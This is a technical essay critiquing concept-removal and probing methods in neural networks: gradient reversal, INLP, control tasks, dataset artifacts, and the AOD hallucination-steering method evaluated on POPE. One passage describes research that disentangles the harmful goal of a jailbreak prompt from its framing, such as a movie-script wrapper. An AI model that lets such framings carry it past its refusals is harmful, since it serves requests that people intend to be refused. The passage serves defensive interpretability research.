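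One possible explanation is that the encoder learned to hide the attribute in its training tweets but not in new ones. To test this, Elazar and Goldberg trained fresh predictors on 90% of the encoder's training tweets and tested them on the other 10%. These predictors were 58–64% accurate, so the encoder had not hidden the attribute even in its training data. On 166,000 tweets that the encoder had never processed, a fresh predictor identified race with 59.7% accuracy, compared with 56.0% on the development tweets.

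Some of the remaining signal came from rare words. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the race experiment with ten random seeds and looked for tweets that at least nine of the ten fresh predictors classified the same way. Words that appeared only in these tweets were significantly rarer in the training data than words from tweets on which the predictors split evenly. Elazar and Goldberg suggest that the encoder received too few updates from rare words to stop encoding what those words indicated about the author.

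Stronger adversaries helped only a little, and not reliably. With five adversaries at once, the fresh predictor's accuracy on race fell from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with two it rose to 57.4%. Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 3 increased the predictor's accuracy to 60.2%, and at $\lambda = 5$ the classifier no longer learned to predict sentiment. Elazar and Goldberg also tried resetting the adversary's weights periodically and letting it train for a while before reversing its gradient, but neither improved the results.

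The earlier two-weight example shows how an adversary's accuracy can average around 50% while the signal remains. When the weights are small, the encoder's weight $w$ and the adversary's weight $a$ circle around zero, so $a$ is zero exactly when $w$ is farthest from it. The adversary then assigns each input a probability of 0.5, but a newly trained predictor could tell the two inputs apart perfectly. Over a full turn, the adversary is right about both inputs half the time and wrong about both the other half, so its accuracy averages 50%. Something similar may have happened with the tweets, but the experiments don't test this explanation directly.

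### A larger gap in text rewriting

Subramanian and colleagues found a much larger gap in accuracy between the two predictors. They studied an encoder for rewriting text in a different style, trained against an adversary to hide the sentiment of its input. Afterward, they trained a new classifier with the adversary's three-layer architecture on the encoder's output. The table shows the accuracy of the adversary and the new classifier for several weights on the adversarial loss.

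| Adversarial weight | Adversary, training data | Fresh predictor, test data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.5% | 93.8% |
| 0.01 | 75.5% | 91.3% |
| 0.1 | 57.6% | 94.5% |
| 1 | 52.8% | 86.1% |
| 10 | 51.9% | 85.2% |

At a weight of 0.1, the adversary's accuracy was not far above 50%, while the fresh predictor did slightly better than it had without adversarial training. Even at a weight of 10, the fresh predictor was 85.2% accurate, compared with 97.7% for a classifier that used the original text.

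The two columns come from different data, but this should have favored the adversary, because predictors usually do better on their training data. Having to follow a changing encoder also explains little of the gap. At a weight of 0, the encoder was changing but not in response to the adversary, and the gap was 4 points. At a weight of 0.1, the gap was 37 points. Most of the adversary's failure therefore came from the encoder's response to that particular adversary. Subramanian and colleagues concluded that rewriting text doesn't require a disentangled representation, and their method has no adversary.

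### A test on a language model

These experiments used small recurrent networks. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, applied a GRL to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 2024 language model. They fine-tuned it to summarize hospital stays while hiding the patient's recorded race from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. The adversary was linear and predicted one of five race categories. After training, they froze the model and fitted two new predictors to its hidden states: a logistic regression, which is linear like the adversary, and a two-layer network, which is stronger.

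On 2,500 balanced test examples, where guessing gives 20% accuracy, the logistic regression reached 20.3% and the network 20.6%. Both results are consistent with guessing, but there was little signal to remove, since the fresh predictors were only about 22–24% accurate without gradient reversal.

The validation results also make it less certain that the signal was removed. On another 2,500 examples, a logistic regression fitted to the same saved model was 22.3% accurate, almost three standard errors above guessing, so the test result may have been partly luck.

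The effect also didn't last. That model came from step 1,200 of training, and by step 2,000 the network's accuracy had risen from 20.6% to 22.8%. The test results for $\lambda = 0$ come only from step 2,000, where the fresh predictors did about equally well with and without gradient reversal, so we can't tell from them whether the GRL or the fine-tuning itself caused the earlier dip. Liu and colleagues recommend running fresh predictors on validation data to choose when to stop training, since the last step may not be the best.

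A stronger signal proved much harder to remove. A logistic regression could predict recorded race with about 32% accuracy from the average of the hidden states over all prompt tokens. Hiding race at the last token didn't change this, so removing a signal from one vector evidently doesn't remove it from other vectors in the same model. Liu and colleagues then attached a two-layer adversary to the average itself, but the best validation accuracies at different reversal strengths were still 30.8–31.4%, compared with 31.6% without reversal.

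### Removing one direction after another

Researchers can also use fresh predictors to do the removing. Each round of INLP, short for *iterative nullspace projection*, trains a fresh linear probe and projects out its direction. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced the method. If the probes' weights are $w_1, \dots, w_k$, the combined map for a yes/no label is

$$P = P_k \cdots P_2 P_1, \qquad P_i = I - \frac{w_i w_i^\top}{\lVert w_i\rVert^2}.$$

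Each round removes one dimension, and the process can stop once a new linear probe does no better than guessing.

One round is often not enough because several directions can each predict the label. In the three-number example from the beginning, removing the best predictor's direction left enough of the concept for a second probe to find. Removing the second probe's direction too leaves only the second number, which is unrelated to the concept. Removing just the mean-difference direction, $(1, 0, 1)/\sqrt2$, would have eliminated the concept in one step and kept two dimensions instead of one.

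*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found a similar advantage in experiments on word vectors. A single projection along the mean difference blocked linear predictors of gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the words' nearest neighbors less. INLP did better on WEAT, a test for stereotyped associations between words.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that each round shortens the hidden states if its probe adds a new direction, so enough rounds can reduce them to zero.

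They also show that the first round can mix features that were separate before. Suppose a state has one number for profession and one for gender, and a correlation in the data has tilted the gender probe's direction to $(0.6, 0.8)$. Two people with the states $(1, 2)$ and $(1, -2)$ have the same profession value. The projection changes these to $(-0.32, 0.24)$ and $(1.6, -1.2)$, so their profession values now have opposite signs. A profession classifier that uses only the first number is unaffected by gender before the projection but depends on it afterward.

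INLP also leaves nonlinear patterns in place, since it uses only linear probes. *Shielded Representations* (2023) replaces the probes with neural networks. If a network assigns the state $x$ the logit $f(x)$, the method changes the state to

$$x - \frac{f(x)}{\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^2}\,\nabla f(x),$$

then trains a new network and repeats. For a linear probe without a constant term, this is the ordinary projection. For a nonlinear network, the gradient $\nabla f(x)$ differs from state to state, so no single concept direction describes what the method removes.

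### Predictors that learn the task themselves

A newly trained predictor can also make a representation look more informative than it is. For example, a probe trained to tell nouns from verbs using a word's hidden state may succeed by memorizing that "walk" is usually a verb, even if the hidden state contains nothing about the word's role in the sentence.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed *control tasks* to measure this effect. For the example above, a researcher would assign each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, relabel the corpus to match, and train the same kind of probe on the new labels. Because the labels are arbitrary, the probe can succeed only by memorizing them. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. In part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective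 than multilayer ones at similar accuracy. Researchers still use the procedure, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025).

But selectivity can be misleading. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks don't resemble real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in a control task it always has the same label. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe reached 74.5% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on the real task. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but another test in the same paper indicated the opposite. The likely problem is that hidden states usually identify the word, and the word determines its random label, so a high control score partly reflects information in the representation.

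A mean-difference direction has no weights to train, so it needs different controls. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) compares such directions with random directions and with directions computed from randomized labels. It measures each result relative to the spread of the control scores, because the two controls differ more in their spread than in their averages.

The main safeguard in a test of removal is to train and test the predictor on separate examples. A large enough predictor can memorize random labels, but this doesn't help it on unrelated examples. The danger is that the two sets overlap. Elazar and Goldberg's gender and age data, for instance, came from 436 users with up to 1,000 tweets each. If the same users appeared in both sets, a predictor could have recognized an author's habits and recalled that author's gender. A control task that assigned each user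 a random label would measure this effect. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by putting each patient's records in only one of the sets.

### The missing check on AOD's residual

Cheng and colleagues trained AOD's adversary to find the label in the residual, but they don't report training a new predictor on the residual afterward. They also don't report the adversary's own accuracy, so their results lack even the weakest evidence of removal. They acknowledge that AOD's objective doesn't guarantee a residual that is statistically independent of the label.

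Some of the signal probably remains. AOD can subtract only one direction, and its adversary gets only 10 to 15 updates in the 600-example test and about 115 to 145 in the main POPE runs. Elazar and Goldberg's adversary made 50 passes over 166,000 tweets and still missed information that a newly trained predictor found. But R-LACE reduced a linear predictor of gender to chance by removing a single direction from BERT's hidden states, so removing one direction can be enough to block linear predictors.

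Training new predictors could settle the question for particular classes of predictor. After freezing $v$, one would collect hidden states from questions not used to train it. The new predictors should include a logistic regression, a three-layer network like the adversary, and a larger network, each trained with several random seeds until its validation loss stops improving. POPE has several questions about each image, so all questions about an image should go into the same data split. As a control, one could assign each image a random label and check that the predictors do no better than guessing on new images.

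The results would need several baselines. The full hidden state shows how much label information was available, and subtracting a random direction should leave nearly all of it. If AOD's residual is as informative as the residual from a random direction, AOD has removed almost nothing. Comparing AOD with the direction trained with $\lambda = 0$ would show how much of any removal came from the adversary, and comparing it with the mean-difference direction would show whether adversarial training was necessary.

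Ordinary accuracy would be a poor measure because a predictor that always outputs "correct" would score about 84.5% on LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers without using the residual. It would score only 50% on *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracies on correct and incorrect answers. In a test set of 1,800 questions, about 280 of LLaVA's answers would be wrong, which gives balanced accuracy a standard error of about 1.6 points near 50%. A test of this size could detect a balanced accuracy of 56% but could not reliably detect one of 52%. More questions would make the test more sensitive, and they would be easy to produce because POPE uses images with existing object labels.

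If the logistic regression succeeded on new residuals, their class means would still differ, and a better estimate of the mean-difference direction could remove the linear part of the signal. If only the networks succeeded, removing any single direction might not be enough. If every predictor failed, that would be good evidence that the signal had been removed as far as those predictors can detect, but only from the last-token state at the layer tested. If the residual still predicted the label, AOD's improvements on POPE would stand, because they come from changing the model's answers. But that result would contradict the explanation that AOD works by removing the hallucination signal from the rest of the hidden state.

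## A concept and the features that accompany it in the data

Even if no new predictor could find the label in AOD's residual, the direction could still encode something other than hallucination. The labels record only whether each answer was right, so any other feature that predicts a right answer in the training data can end up in the direction too.

The argument has three premises:

1. Training uses only pairs of a hidden state and a label, so two datasets with the same pairs lead to the same direction, apart from random variation between runs.
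2. In the training data, both the concept and a dataset artifact predict the label.
3. The pairs don't record which of the two features the researcher had in mind.

Training therefore can't distinguish the concept from another feature that has the same labels. For example, if every cow in a set of photographs stands on grass and no other photograph shows grass, the labels for "cow" and "grass" are identical. A researcher looking for a cow direction and another looking for a grass direction would run the same training and get the same vector.

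In most datasets the artifact and the concept do not always occur together, so some examples separate the two features. Training may then favor one of them, but only because it predicts the label better, is less noisy, or has a larger scale in the hidden state, and an artifact can have all of these properties.

### How removing the signal can tilt the direction

Adversarial training can make this problem worse. Suppose each hidden state consists of two numbers, and the two labels are equally common. The first number is the concept, which is always $+1$ for label 1 and $-1$ for label 0. The second is an artifact, also $+1$ or $-1$, whose sign matches the label in 90% of cases.

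The direction $(1, 0)$ encodes the concept exactly, so a classifier that uses the component along it makes no mistakes. A logistic probe approaches this direction if it trains for long enough. But when $v$ is this direction, the residual is the artifact, and an adversary can predict the label from it with 90% accuracy. The reversed gradient therefore pushes $v$ away from the concept and toward the artifact.

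With label 1 the artifact averages $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$, and with label 0 it averages $-0.8$. The difference between the class means is $(2, 1.6)$, and a linear adversary fails completely only when $v$ points in this direction, which is 39 degrees from the concept. The result is slightly worse with a fully trained nonlinear adversary. For any $\lambda$ above about 0.23, the best direction in this noise-free example is then 45 degrees from the concept, which gives the concept and the artifact equal weight.

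Subtracting the component along the 39-degree direction almost removes the concept from the common state $(1, 1)$, which becomes $(-0.10, 0.12)$. But the rarer state $(1, -1)$, where the artifact doesn't match the label, becomes $(0.88, -1.10)$ and keeps most of the concept.

The size of the tilt depends on how often the artifact matches the label and how large it is in the hidden state. If it matched in 75% of cases, the angle would be 27 degrees. If it still matched in 90% of cases but had the values $+3$ and $-3$, the angle would be 67 degrees, and the direction would be closer to the artifact than to the concept. Balancing the data so that the artifact matches the label in exactly half of the cases removes the tilt. The difference between the means is then $(2, 0)$, and the residual along the concept direction contains nothing any adversary could use.

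### The answer word as an artifact

For AOD, one possible artifact is the answer itself. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions about whether an object is in an image, with the following made-up results.

| | Model answers "yes" | Model answers "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Object present | 480 | 20 |
| Object absent | 120 | 380 |

The model is wrong in 120 of its 600 "yes" answers (20%) and 20 of its 400 "no" answers (5%). A direction that encoded only the model's answer would therefore predict whether the answer was correct, without any information about the image.

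The answer is easy to find in the hidden states that AOD uses. Cheng and colleagues prompt the models to answer in one word and, according to their appendix, record the hidden state at the last generated token, when the model has either just produced the answer or is about to.

Whether the answer predicts errors depends on the model and the questions. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, counted the answers that LLaVA-1.5-7B, with compressed weights, gave to all 9,000 POPE questions. *Beyond the Vision Encoder* (2025) gives accuracy and F1 scores for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Half of POPE's questions are about objects that are present, so these two scores are enough to calculate how often each answer is wrong.

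| Model | POPE set | Wrong when "yes" | Wrong when "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Random objects | 3% | 17% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Common objects | 9% | 18% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Objects that often appear together | 13% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Random objects | 3% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Common objects | 9% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Objects that often appear together | 14% | 10% |

LLaVA's answer does predict correctness, but in the opposite direction to the made-up example, because "no" is wrong more often. Of its 1,281 errors, 944 (74%) were objects it missed and 337 were objects it invented. Cheng and colleagues justify their label by saying that wrong answers on such benchmarks mostly reflect hallucination. If their version of LLaVA made a similar mix of errors, most of the states with label 0 came from missed objects, which people don't usually call hallucination.

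Qwen's "yes" answers are wrong more often than its "no" answers when the absent objects are ones that often appear with those in the image, and less often when the absent objects are random. Over all three POPE sets, the two answers are wrong about equally often. The answer alone is therefore unlikely to explain AOD's Qwen direction if that direction was learned from all of POPE, but it could influence a direction learned from a single set.

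Whether vision-language models say "yes" too often, as they are reputed to, can depend on the benchmark and the images. *HallusionBench* (2023), a benchmark for hallucinations and visual illusions, measures this bias as the share of "yes" answers minus the share of questions for which "yes" is correct. By that measure, LLaVA says "yes" 5 to 9 percentage points too rarely in Jayakumar and Thilak's data. However, *VaPR* (2025) found that versions of LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL favored "yes" on a different benchmark, NaturalBench. The images matter even within POPE. In one of the variants reported in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024), LLaVA-1.5-7B was wrong in 28% of its "yes" answers and 24% of its "no" answers.

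The scoring program can also introduce an artifact. Jayakumar and Thilak tested a rule that picks the answer by comparing the model's scores for the tokens "yes" and "no". LLaVA never produced either token, because it always answered with capitalized versions that begin with a space. On the set with objects that often appear together, the faulty rule counted 924 "no" answers as "yes". Under this rule, "yes" was wrong 37% of the time and "no" 9%, which reversed the relationship between answer and correctness even though the model's output was the same.

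There is no sign that Cheng and colleagues used this rule. They count any answer that isn't a recognizable "yes" or "no" as incorrect, so a formatting failure gets the same label as a hallucination.

The AOD paper argues that the method doesn't simply make the model answer "no" more often, and gives an example in which it recovered a partly hidden chair that the model had missed. But this doesn't rule out that AOD works by shifting the model's yes-or-no answers. If a model misses more objects than it invents, pushing it toward "yes" would also correct errors like this one.

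### Artifacts in image probes

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained probes on false positives and found that the resulting directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62 with those of normal probes, which suggests that normal probes routinely learn artifacts. For comparison, the directions for "sink" and "toilet", two different objects that often appear in the same room, had a cosine similarity of only 0.44.

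Among the normal probes, the car probe responded most strongly to street scenes with roads, plants and buildings. Synthetic images designed to activate the boat and horse probes showed water around the boats and grass or hay around the horses. The building probe relied heavily on the upper corners of the image, possibly because sky there indicates an outdoor photograph. This reliance was hard to notice in the other visualizations and became clear only on a map of how much each part of the image contributed to the prediction.

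Visualizations of mean-difference directions typically looked the same as those of the logistic probes, so replacing a trained probe with the difference between two averages did not remove the background features.

One possible remedy is to subtract the false-positive direction from the normal one. When the cosine between them is 0.62, this turns the normal direction by 38 degrees. For the car probe, it made the road and vegetation much less prominent. But the subtraction can also remove part of the concept. If the horse probe's false positives include cows, for instance, the second probe may learn legs and fur, which horses also have. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues note that adding the false positives to the original training set as negative examples might work better.

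Another remedy is to train the probe to match outlines of the object in each image. A probe trained this way responded more to the shiny metal of cars than to the road. But the method only works for concepts that have a location in the image. It can't be used for wrong answers to questions about absent objects, because there is nothing to outline.

### Correlated labels in theory and experiment

A probe can learn an accompanying feature even if the feature adds nothing to accuracy. Kumar and colleagues prove this for *maximum-margin* probes, which choose the boundary that is as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Logistic regression approaches the same boundary if the classes are separable and training continues long enough.

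Suppose the states with label 1 are split equally between $(1, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$, and the states with label 0 are split equally between $(-1, -1)$ and $(-3, 1)$. The sign of the first number always gives the label, so it is the concept. The sign of the second number matches the label half the time, so it doesn't predict the label by itself. With the direction $(1, 0)$, the nearest states are at a distance of 1 from the boundary. With $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$, every state is at a distance of 1.41. Training a maximum-margin probe therefore gives the second direction, 45 degrees from the concept, because the sign of the second number matches the label in the states closest to the first direction's boundary.

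Adversarial training would help in this example. The class means differ by $(4, 0)$, so the mean difference points along the concept, and the residual is the second number, which contains no information about the label. In the 39-degree example, the long-trained probe found the concept, and adversarial training moved the direction away from it. Adversarial training can therefore damage or improve a direction, depending on whether the artifact correlates with the label across the whole dataset or only among the hardest examples.

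Kumar and colleagues also prove a result about adversarial removal when an encoder should preserve one label, such as profession, and hide another, such as gender. They assume that separate, frozen features represent the two labels and that a trainable linear layer combines them. If gender helps separate the hardest profession examples, some encoder that still uses gender has a larger margin for profession than the clean encoder, which doesn't use it, and leaves the adversary's accuracy unchanged. Under further assumptions about the hardest examples, this encoder also scores better on the combined adversarial objective. The theorem doesn't apply directly to AOD, because AOD's classifier and adversary predict the same label.

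Kumar and colleagues' experiments use trained language models and don't rely on these assumptions. In one dataset, a model predicts whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept to remove is the presence of negation words such as "never". Two others come from Elazar and Goldberg's work on tweets. The fourth is synthetic, which makes it possible to change the concept in the text and observe the effect on the prediction. In each dataset, Kumar and colleagues vary $\kappa$, the share of examples in which the task label and the concept label agree.

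One check started with classifiers that didn't use the concept, because their training examples all had the same value of it. A good removal method should leave such a classifier unchanged. INLP, which repeatedly projects out probe directions, reduced the contradiction classifier to random guessing at every $\kappa$ except 0.5, where the labels were uncorrelated. Adversarial training made a classifier that hadn't used the concept start using it after about six iterations.

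Correlation also limits what we can learn from fresh predictors. If contradiction and negation agree in 80% of examples, a predictor can identify negation with 80% accuracy from a representation that contains only contradiction. Kumar and colleagues found that after adversarial training, the accuracy of predictors for negation stopped falling at a level that depended on $\kappa$. An encoder that had removed negation would be expected to produce this level of accuracy, but one that still used negation could produce it too.

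To distinguish the two cases, they tested the task classifier on the examples where the labels disagree and compared its accuracy there with that of a clean classifier. Adversarial training reduced the contradiction classifier's dependence on negation but did not eliminate it. On the tweets and the synthetic data, it produced no significant reduction. The equivalent test for AOD would measure the classifier's accuracy separately on correct "yes", wrong "yes", correct "no" and wrong "no" answers. A direction that encodes only the answer would do well on two of these groups and badly on the other two.

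### Labeling the artifact

If researchers know what the artifact is, they can label it and train a second adversary to predict it from the projected component, much as domain-adversarial training uses domain labels. This method can fail when the artifact correlates with the concept. In the 39-degree example, the concept predicts the artifact with 90% accuracy, so the second adversary would also push $v$ away from the concept. A linear adversary of this kind cannot predict the artifact at all only when $v$ points along $(5, -4)$, which is 39 degrees from the concept on the other side.

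The second adversary must compare states with the same label. Among states with label 1, the concept is constant and only the artifact varies, so the difference between the two artifact groups is $(0, 2)$. The component along $v$ excludes this difference only if $v$ is perpendicular to $(0, 2)$, so $v$ must be $(1, 0)$, the concept direction.

Comparing states with the same label can reveal the artifact only if both of its values occur with each label. If the artifact matches the label in 90% of 600 examples, only about 30 examples per label are exceptions. If there are no exceptions, as with the cows that always stood on grass, the comparison reveals nothing.

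Balancing the data uses the same information and is simpler, because it needs no second adversary. Researchers can keep the same number of examples of each combination of label and artifact, or give the rare combinations more weight. In the made-up POPE example, the rarest combination is a wrong "no", with 20 cases, so a balanced set would contain only 80 of the 1,000 examples. In the real data, LLaVA gave 337 wrong "yes" answers to the 9,000 questions, so an 80% training split would contain about 270 of them, enough for a balanced set of about 1,080 states. With only 600 states, AOD came within a point of its best accuracy on Qwen.

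However, balancing the answers can make the mean hidden state the same for correct and wrong answers. An answer is correct when it agrees with whether the object is present, and in the balanced set neither the answer nor the object's presence predicts correctness alone. Suppose the hidden state represents the answer and the object's presence as two numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$. Correct answers then have the states $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, wrong answers have $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, and each class has mean zero.

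This case has no mean-difference direction, and a linear probe has nothing to learn. A nonlinear classifier can use the component along $(1, 1)$, which is zero only for wrong answers. But the residual left after removing that component is zero only for correct answers, so a nonlinear adversary can also predict the label perfectly from the residual. A single direction could isolate correctness only if the network also represented the agreement itself, for example as confidence in the answer.

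Retraining AOD on a balanced set would help test whether the answer explains the original result. If the new direction still reduced errors on new questions, the answer could not be the whole explanation. If it didn't, the original direction may have relied on the answer or on the object's presence, although the smaller training set could also explain the failure.

### Varying two factors separately

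Another approach is to build a dataset in which the concept and the artifact vary independently. *Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani et al., 2026) does this for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a language model answer a request it should refuse. Many jailbreaks keep a harmful *goal* but change its *framing*, for example by presenting instructions for cheating on an exam as part of a movie script. In ordinary collections of jailbreaks, certain framings accompany harmful goals, so a probe for one could easily learn the other.

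Farzam and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite existing harmful and harmless prompts with new goals in the same framing and with new framings for the same goal. They also added each goal as a bare request. This produced 6,269 prompts, which they used to form about 87,000 pairs with the same goal but different framings and 89,000 pairs with the same framing but different goals.

ReDAct is a small network trained on the hidden states of a frozen language model. It turns each state into two vectors, one for the goal and one for the framing. A contrastive loss brings the goal vectors closer together for prompts with the same goal and pushes them apart for prompts with different goals. The framing vectors have a corresponding loss. Other losses discourage overlap between the two vectors and require them to contain enough information to reconstruct the original state. ReDAct also uses gradient reversal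 to reduce leakage between the vectors.

To test the separation, they measured how much of each vector's variance the goal and the framing explain.

| Language model | Goal vector: explained by goal | Goal vector: explained by framing | Framing vector: explained by framing | Framing vector: explained by goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 37% | 18% | 22% | 18% |
| Vicuna-7B | 37% | 17% | 26% | 19% |
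| Qwen3-4B | 30% | 18% | 29% | 20% |
| Mistral-7B | 37% | 12% | 23% | 19% |

Each vector is more closely related to its own factor than to the other, but the difference is small for the framing vector in Llama. Some goals don't fit some framings, so Farzam and colleagues expect some dependence between the two in any collection of fluent prompts and did not aim for complete separation.

Part of the apparent leakage could be chance. There are 983 bare requests, so the dataset probably has about 980 goals, with roughly six prompts each. If the percentages cover the whole dataset, goals would explain about 16% of the variance even in random vectors. The 18% to 20% in the last column would then indicate little real leakage, but the 30% to 37% in the first column would also be less impressive.

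The experiment doesn't show how much gradient reversal contributed, because it compares ReDAct with an untrained network, not with ReDAct trained without gradient reversal. The method also handles only two factors, and it depends on GPT-4.1 keeping one factor fixed while changing the other. If GPT-4.1 also altered the tone of the framing when it changed the goal, the pairs would contain a new correlation between goal and framing.

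### Matched examples for a single concept

Researchers often can't list every artifact in advance, but they can try to write positive and negative examples that differ only in the concept. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, call this *delineating* a concept. They did this for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy.

Abdelwahab and colleagues started with 30,000 short passages from old books, chosen without any of the four concepts in mind. For each passage, GPT-4o wrote one text with a given concept and one without it, both following the passage's sentence structure. The researchers varied the setting, such as sports, politics or the workplace, to make the texts more diverse. GPT-4o then labeled all the texts, using instructions that the researchers had refined until its labels matched human labels more than 90% of the time. They kept only the pairs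 whose two texts received opposite labels, which left between 8,296 and 15,350 texts per concept.

Keeping only complete pairs gives each class one text from each passage, so the structure of the original passage can't predict the label, even if no one has thought of that structure as an artifact.

GPT-4o can still add new artifacts. In one pair for ambition, the positive text is '"I aim to reach a million followers this year," announced Jake confidently' and the negative text is '"I need the followers to see this," posted Sarah with certainty.' The texts differ in ambition, but also in the speaker's name, the verb of speech and whether they mention a large number. Differences in names probably average out over thousands of pairs, but large numbers may not, since they are a natural way to express ambition. GPT-4o also both wrote and labeled the texts, so the second round of labeling may miss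 an artifact that it associates with ambition.

Abdelwahab and colleagues ran control tests in which they randomized the labels or the input text. These tests can show that a probe depends on a real relationship between the hidden states and the labels, but a probe that detects an artifact would also pass, because the artifact is also related to the labels. Their probes on the uncontextualized embedding of the last token were close to 50% accurate, so the last token alone doesn't reveal the label. To check the other words, one could train a predictor on word counts alone, see how well it separates the two classes, and then retrain the concept probe on pairs that this predictor gets wrong.

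## Transfer to new data as a test

Matched examples remove only the differences that the matching covers. Testing a direction on a different dataset can expose artifacts that nobody anticipated, because a feature that accompanies the concept in one dataset may be missing from another. Researchers therefore often treat *transfer*, meaning success on data unlike the training data, as evidence that a direction encodes the concept.

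A direction can transfer to new data because it encodes the concept, or because the two datasets share an artifact. It may fail to transfer because it encodes an artifact that the new data lack, or because the network represents the same concept along different directions in different tasks.

### What the new data must change

The table compares a direction that encodes the concept with one that encodes only an artifact, which matched the label in 90% of the training examples. It gives their accuracy on new datasets, assuming the network still encodes both features the same way.

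| Artifact matches the new labels in | Concept direction | Artifact direction |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of cases | 100% | 90% |
| 50% of cases | 100% | 50% |
| 10% of cases | 100% | 10% |

A dataset like the one in the first row is a weak test, since a real concept direction is noisy and may be only 90% accurate. New data distinguish the two directions when they keep the concept but break its link to the artifact, and work best when they reverse that link. Accuracy far below 50% means the direction depends on something whose relation to the label has flipped. Accuracy near 50% is harder to interpret, because a concept direction would also score 50% if the network encoded the concept along an orthogonal direction in the new task.

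Training more probes can help explain a failure to transfer. A probe trained on the new data shows whether the label is linearly readable there. If it is, a probe trained on both datasets can show whether one direction works for both, provided that researchers test it on examples left out of training.

### AOD on POPE's question sets

Cheng and colleagues learned a direction from each of POPE's three question sets and applied it to the other two. Each direction helped most on its own set. The direction from the hardest set, where the absent objects are ones that often occur with those in the image, also improved accuracy on the other two sets in all three models, by up to 6.4 points for InternVL3. They took this as evidence that AOD captures a basic bias of the models rather than artifacts of a dataset.

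The three sets are too similar to support that conclusion. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, built POPE from a single template, "Is there a … in the image?" All three sets use the same 500 photographs from MSCOCO, which has labels for 80 kinds of object. Neuhaus and Hein (2025) point out in *RePOPE* that even the 1,500 questions with the answer "yes" are the same in each set. If Cheng and colleagues learned a direction from a random 80% of one set and tested it on another, about 40% of the test questions could have been in the training data, with the same hidden states and labels.

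The same overlap may affect AOD's main POPE results. Cheng and colleagues describe their 80/20 split as random and don't mention keeping an image's questions together. Each set has six questions per image. If they split by question, the chance that all six are in the test part is $0.2^6$, or 0.006%, so practically every test image would also appear in training. If they pooled the three sets first, each "yes" question would have three copies, and 96% of the "yes" questions in the test part would have at least one copy in training.

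It is unclear how much this would inflate the scores. A single direction trained for about 145 updates can't memorize thousands of answers, but it could pick up features of those 500 photographs.

### Wrong labels as a shared artifact

The POPE sets also share labeling mistakes. Neuhaus and Hein had two people re-annotate all 500 images. Of the questions labeled "yes", 9.3% were mislabeled and another 13.8% were ambiguous, for example because it was unclear whether a scooter counts as a motorcycle or a teddy bear as a bear. Of those labeled "no", 1.7% were mislabeled and 4.3% were ambiguous.

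These errors limit the accuracy a truthful model can reach. The two labels are equally common, so a model that always answered truthfully would disagree with the labels on 5.5% of the questions. Its accuracy would be at most 94.5%, if its answers matched the labels on every ambiguous question, and about 90% if they matched on half of them. Cheng and colleagues report 94.6% for Qwen2.5-VL with AOD, slightly above that maximum.

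The 0.1-point excess is well within the standard error of about 0.5 points, but a truthful model would need to match the labels on nearly every ambiguous question to score that high. More likely, the steered model agrees with some of the wrong labels. Models can do this without AOD. For example, InternVL2.5-26B answered "yes" to 93.5% of the questions labeled "yes", although the object was present or arguably present in only 90.7% of them. It ranked first of 17 models on POPE's main score and tenth after Neuhaus and Hein corrected the labels.

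AOD could learn the annotators' habits because they supply its training labels. When a model correctly denies that a scooter is a motorcycle, its hidden state gets the label for a wrong answer. Such mislabeling can be common. *SpecLook* (2026) speeds up multimodal models by letting them answer early when the answer seems reliable. Of 234 early answers that POPE marked wrong, 137 were right under the corrected labels, and another 41 belonged to ambiguous questions. The share is probably smaller among all answers marked wrong, because these were selected for seeming reliable. Qwen disagrees with POPE on 11% of the questions without AOD, and up to half of those disagreements could be labeling errors.

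A direction that had learned such habits would still transfer well between the three sets, since the same annotations produced all of them. Grading AOD's existing answers against the corrected labels would show, without retraining, how much of the improvement is real.

POPE also has versions based on A-OKVQA and GQA, with 27,000 questions in all (*Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection*, 2025). Moving from MSCOCO to GQA would test for artifacts of the photographs and labels, but not for artifacts of the template or answer words, which stay the same. Asking "Is the image free of dogs?" would separate the answer word from the object's presence, because it swaps the meanings of "yes" and "no".

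### AMBER and the claim of a universal bias

AMBER allows a broader test, because its questions cover objects, their attributes and the relations between them. Cheng and colleagues learned a direction for each of these three types of hallucination and tested each direction on all three. Each direction mainly helped with its own type and generally had little effect on the others. In their analysis, they conclude that the types are geometrically distinct in the hidden state. But they describe AOD in the abstract as capturing a "universal bias", and they say in the introduction that a direction generalizes across all three types.

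These statements could be compatible if "universal" means across difficulty levels and datasets. Each type of hallucination would then have its own direction, which would be stable wherever that type occurs. This hypothesis is reasonable, but it is much narrower than the claim that there is one direction for all hallucinations, and the POPE sets overlap too much to confirm it.

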